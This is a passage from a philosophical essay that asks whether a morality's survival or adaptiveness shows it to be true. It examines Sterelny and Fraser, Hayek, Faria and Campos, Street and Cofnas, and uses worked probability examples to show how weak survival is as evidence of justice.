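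| | Gain for each of 90 villagers | Gain for each of the other 10 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal norms | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Unequal norms | 13 | 3 | 1,200 |

Under the unequal norms, the ten do badly but still have a reason to stay, because they get 3 by staying and only 2 by leaving. If an appropriate distribution is one that keeps people cooperating, both sets of norms qualify, and the unequal set is better because it produces more. The equal norms may be better if "appropriate" means fair, but then the definition relies on a standard of fairness that nobody can get by measuring gains and stability.

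Sterelny and Fraser's closing summary suggests the stability reading, since it describes moral principles as fair enough to give "almost everyone" an incentive to cooperate. A village could therefore be stable while giving nothing to a few people who were too weak to cause trouble. Sterelny and Fraser accept that a group may have to trade off the size of the gains against their distribution, but they offer no rule for doing so.

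They also consider whether cruelty could belong to one of the best sets of norms. They can fairly easily imagine a world where people enjoy the suffering of free riders and so punish them more readily. On their definition, a maxim encouraging that enjoyment could then be true. Some readers will accept this, but others will think that such a world would only have found a nasty way to cooperate. Readers who object in this way must be using some other standard of right and wrong.

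### Rules that nobody can explain

Sterelny and Fraser think people can often see what their norms are for, but the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought they mostly can't. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argues that modern civilisation depends on inherited practices, above all private property and trade, that people adopted without understanding them and often disliked. In his account, groups that kept these practices grew richer and more numerous than other groups, which they displaced or absorbed. He infers that the practices contain knowledge no individual could have worked out, and that people who redesign morality by reason alone are likely to destroy practices whose purpose they don't know.

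Sterelny and Fraser describe a taboo that illustrates how this could work. In some Amazonian communities, pregnant women may not eat fish that prey on other fish. These fish are near the top of the food chain, so they contain high concentrations of toxins. The taboo protects the women and their babies, although the people who follow it attribute something more like a magical property to the fish. If the women had demanded a reason and dropped the rule when nobody could give one, some of their children would have suffered.

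But the taboo doesn't protect people from the same toxin in other foods, whereas understanding the toxin would. We also know the taboo is a good one only because chemists can test the fish. Another community might have an equally old taboo against a harmless food that pregnant women badly need, and someone would have to examine the food to tell the two taboos apart.

Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, shows that Hayek repeatedly denied that survival itself is the test of whether a tradition is good, though critics have often accused him of holding that view. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek writes that traditions which survive group selection are not necessarily good, any more than cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted. In earlier books he had written that a nation may destroy itself through its moral beliefs, and that inherited law can be bad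 enough to need legislation. Whitman adds that evolution would reliably produce the best possible result only if it had unlimited time and a stable environment, and neither animals nor societies have had both.

Hayek's case for the market then rests mainly on consequences. He predicts that abandoning property and trade would condemn much of humanity to poverty and death. This economic claim, combined with the premise that mass starvation is terrible, gives people a strong reason to keep the rules. The historian of economics Bruce Caldwell offers two similar readings in Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009). Hayek may have judged rules by their results, or he may have made no moral claims and only told socialists that central planning would fail by their own standards. In *Normative judgments and spontaneous order*, Sugden (1993) rejects the argument from group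 selection but finds another argument in Hayek, that the rules of the market and the common law help each person pursue their own ends, whatever those are. In all these readings, a rule's age does little to justify it.

That leaves Hayek without a way to pick out the bad rules. Caldwell concedes that Hayek allowed gradual reform but gave no criteria for deciding when to attempt it. *The Current Evidence for Hayek’s Cultural Group Selection Theory* (2010) reports one critic's complaint that, on Hayek's view, the best advice is "to wait and see". But *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a review of Hayek's book, points out that harmful rules can survive for hundreds or thousands of years where all competing groups are weak.

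Another review, *Hayek and the Forces of History*, objects that Hayek's theory seems to require faith that cultural evolution is beneficial. It also reports that early drafts of the book seemed to make population size the criterion of evolutionary success. This would at least give reformers a test, since anyone can count people, but it would rank a valley of 1,000 hungry people above one with 500 who have enough to eat.

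Hayek could answer that his critics also judge from within a tradition. He argued that people who improve one inherited rule have to take most of the others for granted. This is a good reason not to replace a whole morality at once, but any particular rule can still be criticized. For example, the Chinese reformers who opposed foot-binding explained what it did to girls' bodies, and their listeners could judge the practice by the concern that parents already had for their children.

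### Adaptive rules as natural law

Faria and Campos (2021), in *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law*, go much further than Hayek. They argue that rules that help a group survive and reproduce are likely to be objective moral truths, and that maladaptive rules are probably false. They place this view in the natural law tradition, which holds that reason can discover moral rules by studying nature. They read Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas as allowing the content of natural law to vary, so that each society has its own best constitution, although natural law is often thought to prescribe the same conduct everywhere.

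They compare the mind to the immune system, which produces many new antibodies and multiplies those that match an infection. People likewise invent new rules, and the rules that solve a group's problems tend to spread, much faster than genes could change. Competition between groups then removes many of the mistakes.

Faria and Campos answer Hume by arguing that if the function of moral rules is to help groups survive through cooperation, then rules that do this well are good rules, just as a knife that cuts well is a good knife. But a thumbscrew that reliably causes agony is also good at its function, and nobody should use one. Knowing what a thing is for tells us how to judge whether it works, but not whether we should use it.

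Faria and Campos cite Sterelny and Fraser in support, although the two theories measure success differently. Sterelny and Fraser ask whether moral beliefs help people achieve their aims, and they note that beliefs can do this without increasing reproductive success. Faria and Campos make reproductive success the final test. A norm that leaves couples free to have one child, or none, might improve most people's lives while their group shrank. Sterelny and Fraser could approve of the norm, but Faria and Campos would have reason to suspect it was false.

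An obvious objection is that genocide might help a group to spread. Faria and Campos reply that it is usually a poor strategy, because groups often gain more from one another than they would from extermination. They admit the "uncomfortable possibility" that some acts we now find unacceptable may be adaptive in certain circumstances. They also suggest that genocide may be less adaptive than it looks, since most people judge it wrong. This reverses their method by using a moral judgement as evidence about survival. If historians found a people who had exterminated their neighbours and flourished for a thousand years, Faria and Campos would have to call the massacre right or give up the theory, and most of us would give up the theory.

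People who agree that survival is the test of a morality still disagree about which morality passes it. Hayek thought that group selection favoured market morality over tribal morality. In an earlier paper, *Is market liberalism adaptive?*, Faria argued that market morality has maladaptive tendencies and that Hayek had underestimated tribal goals.

### Street's dilemma

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Natural selection can easily explain why, since parents who felt this way would have left more descendants. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street asks how moral realists can reconcile this explanation with their belief in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

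One possibility is that selection had nothing to do with those truths, so it pushed our values in directions unrelated to morality, and we would need extraordinary luck to have ended up with the right ones. The other possibility is that our ancestors survived partly because they could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler explanation is available. Selection linked certain situations to responses that helped people reproduce, roughly as it made the Venus flytrap close on a fly. Adding that the responses were morally correct explains nothing further. She concludes that things can still matter, but that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

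Faria and Campos reply that norms change much faster than genes, so morality can't be a reflex like the flytrap's. That is a fair objection to any theory that explains norms by instinct alone. But fast change doesn't show that norms are getting closer to moral truth, because clothing fashions also change faster than genes and nobody thinks they are getting closer to any truth.

Sterelny and Fraser have a stronger answer. Our ancestors benefited from knowing what made cooperation work. A woman who realised that nobody would cooperate with her again if she cheated was better off than one who didn't. If moral facts just are facts about what makes cooperation work, natural selection would have favoured people who noticed them, as it favoured people who noticed other useful facts.

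Street anticipated this kind of reply. To decide which natural facts are the moral ones, philosophers have to consult their judgements about what is right, and evolution shaped those judgements. The philosopher Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson imagined an intelligent species whose history had led it to regard cannibalism as moral. Its philosophers could use the same method as ours and conclude that the moral facts were whichever natural facts best fitted their convictions. Sterelny and Fraser could accept part of this, since they hold that moral facts depend on what kind of creatures we are, but realists who think cannibalism would be wrong for any intelligent species could not.

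(Michael Dale and Bradford Saad have applied debunking arguments to artificial intelligence, because designers who give a system human values may also be giving it values that such arguments call into question.)

### Power and moral progress

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that groups originally imposed norms by force. He thinks many theories of moral evolution are wrong to assume that people chose which norms to copy. Drawing on Boehm's work, he suggests that majority coalitions controlled human bands from at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, hundreds of thousands of years ago, and deliberately shaped norms for the common good. In any society since, the prevailing norms have depended largely on the balance of power between factions. He adds that norms which frustrate many people's desires are less stable because they are more likely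 to provoke resistance.

This is a serious problem for Hayek. If a king imposed a rule on ten villages, its presence in all ten is evidence of the king's power, not of wisdom the villages had accumulated. The problem is less serious for Sterelny and Fraser, because a majority that deliberately makes rules for the common good is probably paying attention to what helps its members cooperate, though it may care little about anyone outside the coalition.

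Cofnas also considers how a realist might use this history. Early humans could have discovered moral truths by reasoning and enforced rules based on them. Over many generations, people who couldn't live by those rules would have left fewer children, so later generations would have inherited moral feelings that matched the truth. Cofnas thinks this is possible but unlikely. He concludes that moral facts explain nothing that other facts don't, so we should do without them.

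Cofnas gives a similar account of moral progress. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that societies with very different pasts have converged on liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people came to see that those values are correct. Cofnas instead proposes that many people support liberal values because they benefit from them, and that as societies grow richer and suppress violence, their members find it easier to empathise with one another. He argues that empathy has its own evolutionary explanation, so moral beliefs based on it are open to debunking too.

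These causes are plausible. If they are enough to explain the trend, the trend isn't evidence that liberalism is correct, though liberalism may still be correct. Nurses may wash their hands mainly because their employers insist on it, but washing still prevents infection. We know that because researchers have compared infection rates, not because the habit spread. Cofnas himself says that the convergence, taken alone, supports neither side.

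In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues more hopefully that some mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement, especially with the right institutions in place. These mechanisms can work without anyone perceiving a moral truth, just as competition between bakers can lower the price of bread without any baker wanting it lower. Sauer and Cofnas could agree about much of the history, since self-interest and growing empathy might have made societies less cruel whether or not moral facts exist.

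But we still have to judge which changes are improvements. Suppose that over two centuries a country stops flogging criminals and its people stop visiting their elderly parents. Both changes may be lasting results of growing wealth. Calling the first progress and the second decline requires a moral standard that we didn't get from observing the changes.

### The calibration problem

Anyone who wants to use survival as a measure of justice needs some societies already known to be just or unjust. These would serve the same purpose as the melting ice and boiling water that a thermometer maker can use to mark the scale.

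Suppose just social orders have a 0.6 probability of lasting a century and unjust ones 0.5. If an order lasts, we multiply the odds that it is just by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and if it fails, we multiply them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As in the earlier example of just and unjust institutions, one century's record is very weak evidence about whether an order is just.

A longer record would be more informative. If the same figures applied afresh in every century, lasting ten centuries would multiply the odds that an order is just by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the probability from 50% to 86%. This would seem to support respecting ancient institutions, but only if just orders are more likely to survive. If the figures were reversed, with unjust orders at 0.6 and just ones at 0.5, the same thousand years would lower the probability to 14%. The evidence from premodern states, where good government made little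 difference to how long policies lasted, doesn't settle which kind of order is more likely to survive.

To estimate the figures, a researcher would have to sort past societies into just and unjust ones and then count how many of each lasted. Suppose she studies 200 societies, 110 of which lasted a century. She classes 100 as unjust, including 40 with hereditary ranks. Thirty of those 40 lasted. Her colleague agrees with her except that he considers hereditary rank just, so he classes those 40 societies as just.

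| | Just societies that lasted | Unjust societies that lasted | Effect of survival on the odds of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks hereditary rank unjust | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | × 1.2 |
| He thinks hereditary rank just | 90 of 140 (64%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | × 1.9 |

Both have counted correctly. His method now looks better than hers, and he can use it to argue that some other long-lived aristocracy was probably just. She can't show that he is wrong by collecting more dates, because they disagree about hereditary rank, not about how long any society lasted.

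### Two ways to supply the labels

If a just order is one whose norms produce large and stable gains from cooperation, as Sterelny and Fraser define it, researchers can classify societies by measuring those gains, without consulting their own moral opinions. But they would still have to decide what distribution is appropriate and whose gains to count. In the village of 100 people, one researcher could judge the unequal norms better and another the equal norms, and the same measurements would support both judgments.

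Even if they settled that, data about survival would add little. Once a researcher has measured how much people gain from cooperating, how they share the gains and how stable the arrangement is, the definition requires nothing more. Survival data would be useful mainly for societies we know little about except when they began and ended, and even then it would be a weak substitute for those measurements.

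Another way is to use considered judgements, the moral beliefs people hold after calm reflection, as provisional labels. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, and societies around the world approve of returning favours. Researchers could start with clear cases like these, find out how survival relates to them, and apply the result to disputed ones. They could also revise a label if enough evidence counted against it. Similarly, the first people to build thermometers had to begin with their own rough sense of hot and cold, and the instruments later corrected it.

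With odds as weak as those above, however, evidence about survival could hardly correct any moral opinions. Someone who is 95% sure that a social order was unjust would become about 94% sure on learning that it lasted a century, and about 96% sure on learning that it didn't. The evidence would reverse only opinions that were already close to 50%. Also, a pattern found among societies that everybody condemns may not hold for societies that thoughtful people disagree about.

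The labels may also depend on which societies survived, since people learn much of their morality from the society that raised them. Suppose that in 50 villages everyone obeys the elders and in 50 others everyone votes. An earthquake destroys 10 of the first group and 30 of the second. Each surviving village teaches its children that its own system is just, and centuries later each sends one historian to a meeting to classify the original 100 villages. The 40 historians from obedient villages outvote the other 20 and label obedience just. They then find that 80% of just villages survived, against 40% of unjust ones. They correctly calculate that survival doubles the odds that a village was just, but this result reflects only where the earthquake struck.
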